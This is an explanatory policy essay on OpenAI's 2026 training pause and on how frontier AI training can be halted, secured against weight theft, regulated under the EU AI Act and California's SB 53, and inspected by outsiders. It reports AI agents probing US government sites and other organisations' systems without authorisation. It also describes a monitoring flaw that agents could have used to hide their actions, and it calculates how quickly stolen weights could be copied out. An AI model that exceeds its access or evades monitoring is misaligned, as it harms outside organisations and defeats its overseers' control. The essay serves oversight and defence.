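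The public learned of OpenAI's September pause on the 25th. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported it as a decision made that day, so OpenAI either kept the pause quiet for five days or later dated it from the incident. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three days later it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Training restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

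No government ordered any of this. In the week of the September announcement, President Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes".

Pauses are expensive. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would keep about 180,000 H100s busy for 90 days. If they stood idle for 11 days, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the cost would be

**180,000 chips × 264 hours × $2 ≈ $95 million**

The real loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI could use the chips for other work. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found flaws that it then fixed. But managers also have to think about the time they are losing to competitors, and that pressure grows the longer a pause lasts.

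### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Staff use is a significant step because a model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

A new central system can stop any research job in which a model is producing output, including output generated during training. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay at no more than 35 seconds after someone decides to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails.

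Deciding to stop a job is the slow part. In September, monitoring software flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If a job used 10,000 agents, as one of OpenAI's mathematics projects did, and each agent acted every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours. OpenAI's software now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, which should remove most of the delay in similar cases, but a person still has to judge less obvious misbehaviour.

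The written safeguards are less developed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. OpenAI judges its own safety documents, whereas the operator of a nuclear plant writes its safety case for a regulator that can refuse permission.

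### Who can order a halt

Monitoring software or staff can stop a single job, but management makes larger decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes similar commitments from other developers to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

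The committee can check the managers, but it is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it depends largely on what managers tell it.

OpenAI rents most of its computing, so the owners of its data centres could also stop its training, but doing so would stop every OpenAI job on their machines at once. Their control is therefore a poor substitute for OpenAI's own system, though it would be quite a good backup if that system failed or the managers refused to act.

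Someone outside OpenAI would need the authority to call the owner, and the owner would need protection from a claim for damages. Otherwise, an owner that earns hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour from one customer is unlikely to switch that customer off on a suspicion. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require services that host and run models to secure the systems they control. It would be sensible to also give those services a defined role in an emergency halt.

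### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but must notify the European Commission either way. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

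A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, spread evenly over 90 days, would perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. It would pass the EU threshold on the first day and California's on the tenth, so both laws can apply long before a model is finished.

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the authorities | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it | Send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months |
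| Security | "Adequate" protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Decide which attackers to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and protect unreleased weights accordingly | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights, and follow the description |
| Incidents | Report serious ones without undue delay | Report a serious security breach, such as stolen weights, within five days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
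| Enforcement | The Commission can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Most of the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market, so it is less clear how far they apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use.

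SB 53 addresses internal use more explicitly. A large developer must assess whether its own use of a model could cause a catastrophe, including through the model evading human oversight, and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets both laws, covers models released externally and "in some cases internally." OpenAI's new review of models before staff use them seems to go further.

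The weakest part of SB 53 is its definition of an incident. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law did not cover the July break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill before it passed.

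In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes it as a law that OpenAI had opposed. But Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists it among the laws OpenAI has supported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane wants developers to notify any organisation whose security their models bypass during development or testing, if the models materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information. This would be a real improvement, because there is evidently much to report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents since the July incident.

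California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small. At $2 per chip-hour, it would rent 180,000 chips for less than three hours. A public accusation may hurt a company more. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those that New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks and incident reports.

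### Stolen weights

A halt order works only on machines that the developer controls. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights can run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals, using a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the original. The developer can't recall the copy or find out how many more exist. Hardware that encrypts weights while they are in use helps protect them, but not against everyone with access to the building.

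In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for weights, defined by the attackers that each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND considered level 5 out of reach at the time without years of work and help from governments.

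Developers' statements are hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's framework cites ISO 27001, an international security standard, and outside audits. It also says that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and uses approval by more than one person as a control. These measures are sensible, but an outsider cannot tell from a list of them which attackers they would stop.

Anthropic was more specific in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protection for its strongest model. The protection was meant to stop most attackers but not sophisticated state groups, which puts its target below level 4. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These recommendations don't show that Google DeepMind has reached those levels, and both companies'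 documents are older than the current models.

RAND's levels also rank human attackers. A model that is good at hacking starts closer to the weights than most of those attackers, because it already runs on machines that hold a copy.

### Limiting outbound data

Weights are large, and a data centre can limit how fast data leaves it. Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a fast connection of 100 gigabits a second, copying it takes

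**8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds**

At a limit of one megabit a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take 93 days. A thief could first shrink the file by rounding each number in it from 16 bits to 4, which would make the stolen model somewhat worse but cut the time to a quarter.

| Outbound speed | Full copy (1 TB) | Shrunken copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |
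| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 16 megabits a second | 6 days | 35 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

At a gigabit per second, the whole model could be transferred out in less time than OpenAI took to stop the job in September. The access in that incident was limited, and nothing suggests that any weights were taken. But even when monitoring works well, a limit on transfer speed is useful because it gives people time to notice a transfer and decide what to do.

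The lowest practical limit on outgoing data depends on what the machines are used for. A training cluster sends out little besides logs and results, so one megabit a second might be enough with some planning. A cluster that answers 10,000 users at once, sending each one 200 bytes of text a second, needs 16 megabits a second. A thief who used that whole allowance could copy the model in six days, but users would notice that they had stopped getting answers. A thief who used only 1% of it to avoid notice would need about 19 months, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

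The limit has to apply to the combined total across all routes out, or a thief can use several at once. It doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a terabyte drive. Developers also have good reasons to move weights quickly, for example to a second cloud or a new data centre in Abu Dhabi. Each of these transfers needs an exception, and a thief who can approve exceptions can bypass the limit. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to use such controls alongside two-person approval, which is a sensible combination.

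### Should outsiders inspect?

Only the developer can react within seconds, and it knows its systems better than any inspector. OpenAI also deserves some credit for pausing training at considerable cost when no regulator had told it to. But the managers who bore that cost also decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had missed. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified the fixes when Reuters reported this in October.

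On 16 November OpenAI announced a more permanent arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The assessors have less than that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the internal Slack. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

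OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Some limits are reasonable, because a thief could bribe anyone with access to a company's most sensitive systems. The restriction on conversations is harder to defend, because an employee who is worried about a safeguard may not want to raise it with OpenAI listening.

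Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for compulsory standards and independent assessment. In September he also endorsed SB 813, a California bill that would create a process for designating qualified assessors. The EU already has stronger formal powers. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it and restrict its sale in Europe, but it has no comparable power to stop a training run in Texas.

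Inspection would be most useful before a restart. Nobody should have to wait for an inspector's permission to halt a misbehaving model, but there is usually time for an outsider to look at the repairs before it is restarted. OpenAI had 11 days in September to ask METR or Redwood to look at its repairs.
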